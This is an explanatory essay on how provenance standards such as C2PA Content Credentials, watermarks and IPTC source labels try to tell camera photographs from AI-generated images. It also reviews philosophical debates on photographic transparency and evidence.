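# Can provenance standards separate captured from synthesized images?

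## Captured images, generated images and records of origin

Provenance standards are technical schemes for attaching evidence of origin to a picture, so that people who see it later can find out how it was made. Suppose a resident photographs a flooded street from her window with a phone, and someone elsewhere types "flooded street, parked cars, grey sky, phone photo" into an image generator. Both pictures show brown water up to the cars' door handles. A viewer would want to know which street the phone's picture shows, what day it was taken, and whether anyone has added or removed anything since. With the generated picture, she would first want to know that the street wasn't real, and then might ask which tool made the picture, who requested it, and whether the tool started from a real photograph.

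People spot generated images about as well as they would by guessing at random, according to a study that Adobe Research (2026) cites. Paquin, a member of the working group behind the main standard, illustrated a blog post with a picture of a photographer that passes for a photograph but was generated by Microsoft's Copilot. Readers can check this because Copilot attaches a signed record of origin to everything it creates.

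### How a sensor and a diffusion model make a picture

A captured image is one whose visible content comes from light that a sensor recorded on the occasion the picture is presented as showing. The sensor is a grid of millions of tiny light detectors. Light striking a detector frees electrons in the silicon, and more light frees more of them. The camera measures the charge at each detector and converts it to a whole number, which on a 14-bit camera lies between 0 and 16,383. The detectors can't distinguish colours, so manufacturers put a red, green or blue filter over each one. The sensor therefore measures only one colour value at each point, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring measurements. This means that two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are estimates, even when no AI is involved. The software then adjusts brightness and colour, smooths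 out noise and compresses the file. Phones do much more processing. But in the simplest case, each number the camera first records depends on how much light reached the detector from a particular part of the scene.

A generated image, or synthesized image, is one whose visible content a generative AI model produced. Many such models are diffusion models. Their developers take a very large number of captioned pictures and spoil them with random noise in graded amounts. If $x_0$ is a clean picture and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, the spoiled picture at step $t$ is

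$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The developers train a neural network to estimate $\varepsilon$, given the spoiled picture, the step number and the caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from a fresh grid of random numbers. The network estimates the noise in it, on the supposition that the user's prompt is the caption, and the system takes away part of that estimate. It repeats this, typically for a few dozen rounds, and a picture emerges, rough shapes first and detail later. Many systems do the work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, and some generators build a picture piece by piece instead, much as a language model writes text. The street plays no part in any of this. Its water and cars come from patterns in the training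 pictures, from the prompt and from the random starting numbers, and different starting numbers would have given a different street.

Many pictures are partly captured and partly generated, such as the resident's photograph after an editing tool has added a car. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect that such mixtures will make up most media.

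### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies and media organisations. C2PA calls the record a Content Credential, and engineers call it a manifest. If the resident's phone supports the standard, it creates one just after she presses the shutter.

The record begins with statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists twenty standard kinds and requires two of them in every record. One is a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited". An action can carry a field called the digital source type, whose values come from the news-industry body IPTC and distinguish, among other things, a camera's capture from a trained model's output. The other required assertion is the hard binding, which ties the record to one specific file. In the worked example in C2PA's technical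 specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera also adds information about itself and a thumbnail of the photograph.

The hard binding is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit number from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same number, but changing one pixel by one shade gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first. The phone hashes the picture and writes the result into the record, and anyone can later hash the picture again and compare. Because the test is exact, a website that shrinks the picture breaks the match, as a forger's edit would.

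Next the phone's software draws up the claim, a short structure that lists the assertions together with a hash of each. Then it signs the claim. Signing uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anybody may have. From the claim and the private key the software computes a signature, and a person with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key produced it for exactly this claim. The signature covers the claim, the claim covers the assertions, and one of the assertions covers the picture. Tampering at any level therefore leaves a mismatch somewhere. (All this assumes that nobody can forge the signature itself. C2PA plans to add signatures designed to withstand quantum computers once the common software libraries support them.)

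A valid signature shows that a key signed the claim, but it doesn't identify the key's holder. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular holder. The certificates follow X.509, the format that web browsers use to check that a banking site belongs to the bank. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities, and checking software traces the certificate back to one of them. C2PA also runs a conformance programme that examines cameras, phones and editing software against security requirements, and the authority records the security level a product has reached in its certificate. Because certificates expire, the signer can have an outside time-stamping service confirm that the record existed while the certificate was still valid. The record need not name the photographer, because the core specification covers the file's history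 and naming a person requires an optional extension.

If the resident later crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new record that lists the original as an "ingredient". When it opens the original, the software runs the hash check on its pixels and records the result. The new file usually doesn't include those pixels, so later viewers can't repeat the check and have to rely on the recorded result.

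A generator's record has the same parts as the phone's. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives a sample for a picture from a fictional tool, "Fabrikam Text2Image". It contains a "created" action, a date and time, the tool's name and version, and the source type for a model's output. The assertions differ from those in the phone's record, but the cryptography is the same, since a hash function works the same way on pixels from a diffusion model as on pixels from a sensor. The standard separates captured from generated pictures by a field that the signing product fills in, so a viewer has as much reason to believe the entry as she has to trust that product and its maker.

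### Watermarks

The signed record is usually stored in the file alongside the pixels, where it is easily lost. Adobe Research acknowledges that many platforms remove such data when a user uploads a picture. A watermark is stored in the pixels themselves. An encoder changes their values too slightly for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching decoder can still detect after some compression or cropping. According to Young and colleagues, the pattern usually encodes provenance information, or at least an identifying number for looking it up.

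C2PA uses watermarks in that second way. The number leads to a copy of the Content Credential in an online store, so the record can be recovered if it is stripped from the picture. A fingerprint can also be used to recover the record, without altering the picture. Software computes a rough summary of how the picture looks and searches a database for near matches. These matches can be wrong, and C2PA recommends that a person review them.

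Other watermarks work without any record behind them. Google's SynthID marks the output of Google's own generative models, and Google opened its detector for general use worldwide in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). Such a detector measures how strongly the watermark's pattern shows in the pixels and reports a match if the measure passes a threshold. A match means that the picture, or part of it, has probably been through a system that applies this watermark. If there is no match, the pattern was only too weak to detect, which could be true of the resident's photograph, a picture from another company's generator that doesn't apply this watermark, or a marked picture that someone had damaged enough. The test is statistical, unlike the exact hash check, and determined people can remove or forge watermarks. Young and colleagues therefore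 want public checking tools to rely on a valid signed record, or on a watermark that leads back to one.

### What a valid record settles

A tick beside the resident's picture in a checking tool means that the pixels and the statements about them have not changed since they were signed, and that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list.

A valid signature does not prove that the record is true. The phone's clock may have been wrong by a year. A software fault may have let the phone accept a picture from elsewhere, enter "captured by a camera" in the source field and sign the record. Every hash would still match and the tick would still appear. Even when the record is accurate, the picture can mislead people about what happened. The street may be part of a film set, or someone may repost the photograph as this week's flood in a different town.

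C2PA directly secures only the integrity of the provenance record. The specification disclaims any "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". But it defines authenticity as a property of facts that can be cryptographically verified as free from tampering. Under that definition, a false statement is authentic if someone signed it and nobody has altered it since. Few people who see the word "authentic" beside a news photograph will understand it that way.

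The standard relies on the signer for the truth of the record. The conformance programme helps, since a product that protects its key and camera software well is harder to trick into signing a falsehood. However, a claim lists the assertions the signer created separately from those it merely gathered, and C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. Young and colleagues hold that a conventional offline device cannot give high-confidence results at all, and that makers need to build secure enclaves, which are isolated and protected parts of the hardware, into cameras before anyone relies on their records. This is a problem for certifying real photographs, because a camera is in the hands of its owner, who may want to cheat, whereas an online generator signs on its company's servers, out of the user's reach.

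People who work on provenance promise little about what actually happened in front of the lens. Sony explains in a footnote to *Camera Authenticity Solution* that the service verifies how a photo was created, not whether what people claim it shows is true. *Content Credentials* (2025), a paper by the US National Security Agency with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, compares the record to the nutrition label on food. Adobe Research adds that an unedited photograph can appear in a misleading context, and that a generated image can be a good way to tell a factual story. So even a perfect separation of captured from generated images would not show which ones are deceptive.

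### History and present use

The idea of trustworthy capture is older than image generators. Around 2011 the human rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which builds privacy software, began making tools for it, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS argued for a "Proof Mode" on every camera and took the idea to large technology companies, including Apple, in about 2016 and 2017, but they were too early. Adobe formed its Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, Microsoft and the BBC led a parallel effort called Project Origin, and in 2021 the two groups founded C2PA to unify the work. Sony began field trials with news organisations in 2023, and that October Leica's M11-P became the first camera on sale with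 Content Credentials built in. The NSA paper reported in January 2025 that the specification was on a fast track to become ISO standard 22144. The conformance programme, which gives the trust list most of its meaning, began only in 2025. By July 2026 C2PA was calling the specification an international standard, though its guidance still cited C2PA's own version number, 2.4.

C2PA (2026) says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. Adobe Research gives roughly the same number for membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, so the figure may be closer to a count of supporters than of working products. Far fewer cameras support the standard. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that, as of 2 December 2026, individual photographers can sign stills on ten Sony models with a licence that costs $24.99 a year. Leica builds signing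 into several cameras, and Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026. Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw and has not brought it back. Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the standard but have not released anything.

Phones matter more because people take so many pictures with them. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 line was the first to put a Content Credential in every photo its camera app takes. Apple (2026) has added a mode to the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the sensor's data, but the user has to select it, and it uses Apple's own signature instead of C2PA's scheme (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026).

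Some companies have chosen to mark what their image generators produce. Copilot signs all its output, Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's image tools adopted Content Credentials in 2023 and 2024, and Google's models apply SynthID. But Paquin points out that a system built to deceive can leave the credential off, and Young and colleagues expect more and more content to come from models running on people's own devices, where safeguards are easy to hack.

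A picture without a record might therefore have come from such a model, from a platform that stripped the data, or from one of the many cameras that don't sign their images. C2PA's explainer begins its answer to whether people should distrust such pictures with "Maybe." The NSA paper advises against distrusting a picture because it lacks a record, but says the public may come to do so anyway if credentials become common.

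## What ties a photograph to the thing photographed

A viewer who trusts a Content Credential learns that a camera captured the picture, but how much that matters depends on what capture guarantees. Philosophers were arguing about this decades before anyone signed an image. Much of the argument starts from Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984), which maintains that photographs are transparent, meaning that we see things through them. On this view, someone who looks at a photograph of her dead great-grandfather sees the man himself, though she sees him indirectly, by seeing a piece of paper, and has no illusion that he is in the room. Walton meant this as literally as a driver who says that she saw a lorry in her mirror, and he warned readers not to take it as a colourful way of saying that the photograph looks like the man or stands in for him.

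Walton groups cameras with mirrors, microscopes and telescopes, as tools for seeing what the naked eye can't. A mirror helps us see things round a corner, a microscope tiny things, and a camera things that are far away or long gone. The delay is no special difficulty on this view, because people already speak of seeing a star explode through a telescope millions of years after the explosion. Walton excludes paintings from this group. In *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Abell finds three conditions in his explanation for excluding them, each necessary for seeing one thing through another.

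### Walton's three conditions

A photograph must depend on the scene it shows, so that if the scene had been different, the picture would have been too. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. If the great-grandfather had smiled, for example, the print would show a smile. Mirror images also have this dependence, and so do careful portraits, since a painter who sees a smile paints one. Dependence alone therefore can't separate photographs from paintings.

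A sketch depends on its subject through the artist's beliefs, while a photograph depends on its subject regardless of what the photographer believes. Walton imagines an explorer who comes back from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If they are sketches, they show a dinosaur because he believed he saw one. He would have drawn the same animal if he had been hallucinating, and he would have drawn a tree if he had mistaken a real dinosaur for a fallen tree. If they are photographs, the camera would have recorded the dinosaur whatever he took it for, and it could not have recorded one he only imagined.

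Walton first called the camera's connection with the scene "mechanical", but later found the word unclear. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) quotes his replacement wording, which amounts to a test of whether the picture would change with the scene if everything the photographer and everybody else believed stayed the same. The photographer's beliefs determine where she points the camera, which lens she uses and when she presses the shutter. Beyond that, she has little control over what appears in the frame, so photographs are full of things that nobody chose to include. Walton's examples are stray chickens, facial warts and dirty dishes. The test doesn't rule out later tampering, and Walton grants that viewers have to assume there was no "monkey business" in the processing.

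Suppose that a machine detects the light from a scene and prints an accurate description in words. Its output depends on the scene and not on anyone's beliefs, but reading the printout is not seeing the scene. Walton therefore adds a condition about the mistakes people make. When we look at things or at photographs of them, we confuse things that look alike, whereas readers may confuse things whose names are merely spelled alike. A reader of descriptions easily confuses a house with a horse or a hearse or, in a longer extract that Magnus quotes in a blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* (2022), a madam with a madman. Someone who looks at the things themselves, or at pictures of them, is more likely to confuse a house with a barn, or a cat with a puppy.

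Magnus says most writers on photography have passed over this condition, and revives it to argue that nobody sees Lincoln through a generated image of him. The condition also matters to anyone who uses pictures as evidence. If only things that look alike can be confused, a viewer knows to check whether the picture shows a similar car, or the man's brother. If things whose names are spelled alike could be confused, a sharp, detailed picture might show a horse where there had been a house, and nothing in it would make the viewer suspicious.

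Martin, a philosopher at Indiana University, objected that the argument would also cover seismograms, footprints, and photographs so badly focused that they show nothing recognisable. These are caused as mechanically as a portrait photograph, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Walton (1986) replied in *Looking Again through Photographs* that some of Martin's examples would count against perception of every kind if they counted against photographs, and that the others rested on a misunderstanding, since he had claimed that mechanical causation was only part of seeing. The seismogram fits his scheme quite well, because an analyst who misreads one may mistake a quarry blast for a small earthquake, and the two events don't look alike. The unfocused photograph is harder to place. Its few visible features do depend on the scene, so whatever it lacks must be a matter of degree.

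### Whether it is really seeing

A woman who sees a cup on her table sees that it is in front of her, and she can reach for it. When she looks at a photograph of Lincoln, she can tell where the paper or screen is, but not where Lincoln is. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll held that a person doesn't literally see a thing if she has no idea where it is in relation to herself, and they concluded that photographs are not transparent.

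In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin recount Walton's answer, in which a viewer sees a carnation reflected through a long series of mirrors. She doesn't know how many mirrors there are or how they are angled, so she can't say where the flower is, but surely she sees it. Moon accepts the counterexample and goes on to propose other conditions for seeing.

Cohen and Meskin agree with Currie and Carroll that seeing an object depends on its spatial relation to the viewer, but they explain this in terms of information rather than belief. A sceptic who doubts everything still sees the carnation in front of her, and so perhaps do babies and animals that have no beliefs. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room because the reading would change if the room warmed up. It carries none about a separate room that happens to be equally warm, since a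 change there would not affect the reading. Cohen and Meskin argue that a person sees an object through a process only if the process carries information in this sense about where the object is in relation to her. Mirrors meet this condition, even in a long series, because moving the carnation would change the reflection. Photographs do not, because a man can carry a photograph of his grandmother across the room, changing her position relative to him, without changing the picture.

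The condition is hard to apply consistently to live video and telescopes. A live feed fails it because, with a longer cable, someone could move the monitor twenty feet without changing the picture. But someone could also rebuild a telescope with extra mirrors and lenses so that the eyepiece sits three feet to the left and the image stays the same. Cohen and Meskin reply that the rebuilt instrument is a different telescope. By that reasoning, the monitor with the longer cable seems to be a different video link too.

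In *Seeing Through Photographs*, Mizrahi (2021) defends transparency by arguing that photography is a visual medium like air, water and glass, which transmit the visible properties of distant objects to a perceiver. Her account also covers digital pictures. In a passage that Magnus quotes, she describes the pixels as "individually correlated" with properties of the light rays that the lens selects. This is slightly too simple, because software estimates most of the colour values, but it does so from neighbouring measurements of light from the same scene. Yetter-Chappell (2018) defends literal seeing in many cases that conflict with common sense, and asks whether one might see the stars through a star chart, which may make the word "see" too broad to be of much use.

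Magnus isn't sure that "seeing" describes what we do with a photograph of Lincoln, but he is sure that looking at one resembles ordinary sight in a way that looking at a painting doesn't. The choice of word doesn't matter much. A juror with a photograph of a road accident needs to know whether the lorry's position in the picture depended on its position in the road, and she can find that out without deciding whether she is seeing the lorry.

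### Dependence as evidence

Currie rejects transparency but accepts that a photograph depends on its subject. He calls this kind of dependence natural if it doesn't go through the picture-maker's beliefs and intentional if it does. In later work he describes photographs as traces, like footprints and death masks. A thing has to exist to leave a trace, so a camera can photograph only an actor playing Sherlock Holmes, though an artist can paint Holmes himself.

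Scott Walden's deflationary account also doesn't depend on the claim that viewers literally see the thing photographed. He holds that truth in photography is the truth of the thoughts viewers form when they look at a picture. Photographs have an advantage because the photographer's thoughts play so little part in forming the image, which gives viewers good reason to trust the thoughts they form.

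Cohen and Meskin explain viewers' trust in photographs partly by how viewers categorise pictures. Viewers believe that photographs are generally informative, so they trust a picture they recognise as a photograph. They know that paintings may be inaccurate, so they trust a painted portrait less, even though some portraits are as accurate as photographs. Viewers can trust a few other kinds of picture in the way they trust photographs. Birdwatchers, for example, recognise ornithological illustrations and rely on them. Because trust depends on the category, viewers will give an altered photograph more weight than it deserves as long as it still looks like a photograph. In a footnote written when digital editing was getting cheap, Cohen and Meskin add that people might stop trusting the whole category if they had to allow for unreliable pictures they couldn't identify. The makers of provenance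 standards are in effect trying to keep photographs a category that people can recognise, now that looking at the picture is no longer enough.

According to Abell, this explanation leaves out what makes the trust reasonable. Television viewers also recognise court drawings as a kind and believe them to be informative, yet broadcasters would replace them with photographs if judges allowed it. She starts from two things photographs do well. They convince people that something existed, as photographs of the extinct Tasmanian tiger do, and they reveal easily overlooked details, which is why detectives study them. Both require a picture to come from a reliable process, and the second also requires it to be rich in detail.

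Both ideas rest on information, which Abell defines by counterfactual dependence. A feature of a picture carries the information that an object had some property if the picture would have lacked the feature had the object lacked the property. For evidence of the kind she has in mind, the picture must also depict the object as having the property. A colour negative carries information about the colour of a dress, but a lawyer who wants to persuade a jury that the dress was red will bring the print, because the dress doesn't look red in the negative.

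Richness is the amount of information a picture carries in this visible form. If moving one hair on a woman's head would have moved a hair in her portrait, the portrait carries information about that hair. If the portrait would have been different only if she were bald, it carries only the information that she had hair. A badly focused photograph may be perfectly accurate and still carry little information, which answers the question Martin's example left open.

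Reliability is harder to define. Abell doubts that a simple probability will do, and turns instead to possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have gone, which are nearer to one another the more alike they are. Take any picture that the process might produce. Let $w_1$ be the world nearest to ours in which the picture exists and its object was as the picture shows it. Let $w_2$ be the world nearest to $w_1$ in which the same picture exists but its object was different. The process is more reliable the greater the distance

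$$d(w_1,w_2).$$

We can judge how closely a picture is tied to its subject by how much would have had to happen differently for that same picture to be false. A sketch could often have been false just because the artist felt like flattering the sitter, whereas for a snapshot from an ordinary film camera to be false, somebody would have had to build a set, find a double or work at length in a darkroom.

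People need reliability and richness in different proportions. Someone who wants to know whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground needs reliability more than richness. A stylist browsing photographs of the Paris catwalks for ideas wants richness, and a detective needs both. A process can also be reliable about some features and useless for others. Black-and-white film gives good evidence of shape but almost no evidence of colour. A camera should therefore be judged by which features its pictures record reliably, which a single grade for the whole picture would hide.

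Photographs usually do well on both counts, and Abell traces this to the way people make them. An artist puts down one mark after another, so detail takes time, and the scene may change before she has finished. Most cameras record every part of the view at once. They are reliable because most of them, given the same scene, produce an accurate picture of it. Robert Hopkins had argued that photographs are necessarily accurate, because camera designers intend us to see in a photograph whatever caused it. Abell answers that what designers intend is an empirical matter. Designers could build cameras that misrepresent things, as the maker of a distorting lens does, and she suggests that they mostly haven't because they assume customers value accuracy. If customers came to want something else, photographs in general could become weaker evidence.

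Abell also distinguishes edits that preserve the dependence from edits that break it. Software that widens every face by the same rule preserves it, because a broader nose on the sitter still gives a broader nose in the picture. Such tools make misrepresentation easy, so they lower the reliability of digital photography as a whole. Retouching pixel by pixel replaces the camera's work with the retoucher's, and for Abell the result is no longer purely photographic. Photography itself remains as reliable as before, but a viewer who doesn't notice the retouching will trust the picture too much. By identifying how a picture was made, records of origin could keep viewers from trusting a retoucher's or a generator's work as they would a camera's, but they can't make the process itself reliable.

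### What may happen after the exposure

The same dependence that makes photographs useful as evidence in court made Roger Scruton doubt, in 1981, that photography could be a representational art. He thought an ideal painting stands in an intentional relation to its subject, because the painter expresses a thought about it in how she paints. An ideal photograph stands in a purely causal relation to its object and shows how that object looked at one moment. On his view, taking a photograph is therefore like holding up an empty frame, since we are interested only in the things beyond it. *Action and Standing a Round* summarizes his view as holding that a person can intend to take the photograph but can't intend the image.

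Many people have objected that photographers express thoughts through lighting, framing and timing. Scruton answered that in a pure photograph these choices only direct attention to the object. He admitted that the pure cases are "logical fictions" and that most actual photographs and paintings depart from them. Costello (2017), in *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?*, objects that causes and intentions don't compete in the way Scruton needs, because any intentional act has to work through causes. A photographer who waits for a cloud to pass is using the causal process to get the picture she intends.

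Costello is one of several philosophers who have since developed what he calls the new theory of photography. Its central idea comes from Dawn Phillips (now Dawn Wilson), whose *Photography and Causation* (2009) argued that Scruton had not taken the causal history of photographs seriously enough. Light from the scene forms an image inside the camera, and film or a sensor records information from it. She calls this recording the photographic event. There is no photograph until someone develops the film or software processes the data into a visible image, and other software could turn the same data into sound. When the photographer Garry Winogrand died, he left 2,500 rolls of undeveloped film. On the new theory, those rolls stored thousands of photographic events but no photographs.

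Scruton's comparison of a photograph with a frame or a mirror fits only the light image at the start of the process. In a dark room with a pinhole facing the Eiffel Tower, the image on the far wall changes with the weather during daylight, whereas a photograph taken on a sunny day always shows a sunny day. Photography also includes every step between the recording and the finished print, and people often make decisions during those steps. Phillips therefore holds that independence from the photographer's mind need not define a photograph.

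The new theorists disagree about how much may happen in between. Paloma Atencia-Linares counts a technique as strictly photographic if it consists solely in controlling how light falls on, and interacts with, a light-sensitive material. Costello finds this boundary arbitrary. A printer who darkens part of a picture by letting more light through her hands is using a strictly photographic technique. But she can get the same effect by rubbing the wet paper with a cotton bud, which warms it and speeds up the developer, and that technique seems not to count. In the symposium *The New Theory of Photography* (2018), by Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues, Atencia-Linares replies that the rubbing also controls what the light does to the paper, and that in any case she was defining a photographic means, not a photograph.

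Whichever side of that exchange is right, her definition can't serve as a test of evidence, and she didn't propose it as one. Using only light, a printer can expose two negatives onto one sheet of paper and show a man in a room he never entered.

Dominic Lopes goes further and counts an image as a photograph if its making includes a photographic event and then some process that produces a visible picture, even painting by hand. Gerhard Richter made *Betty* by projecting a slide onto canvas, tracing the outlines and painting them in, and Lopes accepts it as a photograph. Costello asks what would follow if Richter did the same with a picture of Cologne Cathedral and then smeared and scraped the paint until only a grey surface remained. The result would still have a photographic event in its history. Atencia-Linares argues in the symposium that, because a photocopier records light, a photocopied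 handout with doodles in the margin ought to be a photograph by Lopes's definition.

Abell's remedy, in the same symposium, is to require that the picture also carry information from the event in its past, through a type of channel that carries information well. Copying the outlines and colours of a projected slide is such a channel, even though the painter has to judge whether the paint matches. Memory is not, so if Richter scraped the canvas to grey and repainted the cathedral from memory, Abell would not call the result a photograph, though it might look much as it did before. She admits that she can't say without arbitrariness how good the channel has to be. That difficulty will remain, because any loss of information between sensor and file is a matter of degree, and whoever labels the images has to draw a line somewhere.

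The new theorists were chiefly concerned with art. A definition of photography that leaves room for artists was never likely to settle what a newspaper should print, and Lopes leaves that to the rules of particular trades. The Associated Press, for example, adopted a policy in 1989 against changing the content of a press photograph. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* fired Brian Walski after it emerged that he had merged two photographs, taken moments apart, of a British soldier and civilians near Basra. Light from the scene had supplied every part of the picture, but Walski had arranged the parts. Magnus has a similar case, in which a photograph of a hat is pasted onto a photograph of Lincoln. Both pieces keep their connection with what they show, but Lincoln never wore the hat. Any test of dependence must therefore cover how the parts relate to one another as well as the parts themselves.

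Some interventions help the viewer. Radiologists and astronomers assign arbitrary colours to different tissues or gases to tell them apart more easily. Where each colour appears depends on what was there, and a specialist learns more from the result than from a plain grey image, though a layman may mistake the assigned colours of a nebula for its real ones.

Drawing can be belief-independent too. Lopes points out that people can draw by following the look of a thing without forming any view of what it is. Galileo carefully copied the patches of light and dark he saw on the Moon through his telescope, and learned from his drawings that its surface was pitted. Abell cites an experiment on an illusion in which equal discs look unequal. People misjudge the sizes, but when they reach for a disc, their fingers open to the correct width. The information that guides a person's hand can evidently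 differ from what the person consciously sees.

Cameras don't record every difference in a scene. In the symposium, Abell borrows Costello's example of Lee Friedlander's *Stems*, photographs of flower stems in vases in which only a shallow zone is in focus. An extra stem at the back of the vase would not have changed the picture unless Friedlander had noticed the stem and adjusted his camera. We therefore have to judge dependence separately for each detail, since a photograph can depend closely on the front of a vase and hardly at all on the back.

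### Four tests

A picture's value as evidence depends on its connection to the scene, regardless of whether we see the scene through it or whether it should be called a photograph. We can examine that connection by asking four questions.

1. The light test: did light from the scene, recorded on the occasion that the picture is said to show, supply its visible content?
2. The difference test: would each visible detail, and the arrangement of the details, have looked different if the scene had been different in that respect?
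3. The belief test: does that dependence hold with everyone's beliefs about the scene kept fixed?
4. The likeness test: when something goes wrong, does the process or the viewer confuse things that look alike?

A snapshot of a birthday party, taken on colour film and developed and printed by a machine in a shop, passes the light test because light from the room altered the film. The doorway at the back is black because almost no light came from it, which is no objection to the test. Wilson, replying to the philosopher Pettersson, who doubts that photographs need light at all, reports Pettersson's suggestion that we understand the photographic event counterfactually. If someone had switched on a lamp behind the door, the film would have recorded it.

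The snapshot passes the difference test for the number of candles, the hand on a shoulder and who stood next to whom. It fails for the titles on the bookshelf, which are out of focus. Where the film couldn't resolve a difference, it recorded a blur rather than false titles, and the viewer can see the blur and allow for it.

The snapshot passes the belief test because the tenth person appears in it even if the photographer thought that only nine people were in the room. The case would be a little different if a technician had corrected the colours by eye, because the colours, though not the shapes, would then depend partly on somebody's judgement. Abell mentions photographers who put a colour chart in the scene and later compare the chart in the print with a real one, which gives accurate colours only if the photographer wants them and isn't colour-blind. The snapshot also passes the likeness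 test, since a viewer might confuse an aunt with her sister, who looks like her, but would be unlikely to confuse her with an ant, which only has a similar name.

A courtroom sketch fails the light test as stated here. Light from the defendant reached the artist's eye, but no film or sensor recorded it, and the artist made the marks herself in chalk. The sketch does moderately well on the difference test. If the defendant had shaved off his beard, she would have drawn him without one, but one button more or less on his jacket would probably not have changed the drawing. She may draw four neat buttons because jackets usually have about that many, with no blur to warn the viewer that the detail is unreliable.

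A court sketch depends on the defendant's appearance mostly through the artist's beliefs about it. If she thinks he is smirking, she draws him smirking. She may sometimes copy the line of a jaw without forming a belief about it, as Galileo did with the shadows on the Moon. In Abell's view, professional norms and the fear of losing her job keep her honest and make court drawing more reliable than most drawing. But an artist who wanted to make the defendant look better or worse could still do so with a few strokes.

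Because the artist drew what was in front of her, her errors mostly involve confusing things that look alike. If she finishes the picture at home from notes, she may also confuse words that look alike. For example, she could misread "scarf" as "scar" and draw a scar on a witness's neck. If the parties later disagree about whether the defendant wore a wedding ring, a sharp photograph of his hands could settle the matter, whereas the sketch would show only whether the artist noticed a ring or thought she did.

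## The labels the standard uses for an image's source

A viewer usually can't run the four tests herself, because she wasn't at the scene and doesn't know what the software did afterwards. If the picture has a Content Credential, her best clue is the digital source type. Its value comes from a fixed list so that all checking software interprets it the same way. C2PA requires a value with every "created" action, whether the file began in a camera, a drawing program or a generator. Software that opens an existing picture doesn't have to give a value for that action, but it can give one for each later edit.

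C2PA takes most of its source labels from a list by IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, whose members are news agencies, publishers and software vendors. IPTC started the list in 2008, mainly to record whether a digital picture came straight from a camera or from a scan of a negative, slide or print. Everything made on a computer shared one label, "created by software". In June 2022 IPTC replaced that label with several more specific ones, including one for the output of trained models. It deliberately left out "deepfake", explaining in its proposal that the labels describe how something was made, not the intent behind it. A generated birthday card therefore gets the same label as a generated picture of a politician taking a bribe.

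The definitions below paraphrase IPTC's *Digital Source Type* (2024), and most of the examples come from IPTC's user guide for photographers and editors.

| Value | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A digital camera captured the picture from real life | Photograph from an SLR or a phone |
| computationalCapture | A device merged several frames automatically, using signal processing or non-generative AI | High-dynamic-range phone photograph |
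| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm that a person started or configured altered the picture without changing its main content | Sharpening, noise reduction |
| humanEdits | One or more people altered the picture with non-generative tools | Retouched magazine photograph |
| compositeCapture | Someone combined several elements, all captured from real life | Photoshop composite of photographs |
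| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the picture | Photograph altered with Generative Fill |
| compositeSynthetic | Someone combined several elements, at least one of them generated | Photoshop composite with one generated source |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model trained on captured content created the picture | Picture made from a text prompt |
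| screenCapture | A device copied the contents of a screen | Screenshot |
| print | Someone digitised a non-transparent original | Scan of a photographic print |

The label compositeCapture would apply to both Brian Walski's merged picture from Basra and a collage of holiday photos. In July 2023, IPTC added compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia for inpainting, in which a generative model fills in part of a picture, and outpainting, in which the model extends the picture beyond its edges. OpenAI had demonstrated outpainting by extending Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* to show a room around her.

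### The 2024 revision

In September 2024 IPTC added five values, retired two and renamed eight, after consulting C2PA, Google, Adobe and the camera industry association CIPA, among others. It added computationalCapture because modern phones and cameras may combine several frames into one picture without any action by the photographer. The value humanEdits replaced "Original media with minor human edits" because IPTC considered it subjective which edits count as minor. For a similar reason, "Digital creation" replaced "Digital art", so that archivists don't have to decide what counts as art. The other two additions were screenCapture and a general value for composites whose elements may or may not be generated.

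The renamed values kept their machine-readable identifiers so that existing software would keep working. For instance, "Trained Algorithmic Media" became "Created using Generative AI", but files still contain trainedAlgorithmicMedia. As a result, the date of a record matters. If a phone signed a photograph as digitalCapture in 2023, the viewer can't tell from that value whether the phone merged frames, because the value for merged frames didn't exist yet.

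### Generative and non-generative tools

After the revision, the vocabulary mainly distinguishes generative from non-generative tools. Altering a photograph by hand produces the value humanEdits, while using a generative model produces one of the values that mention trained models, regardless of the size of the change. This distinction makes practical sense because editing software can detect which of its tools the user picked and fill in the field automatically, but it can't easily determine whether a change matters.

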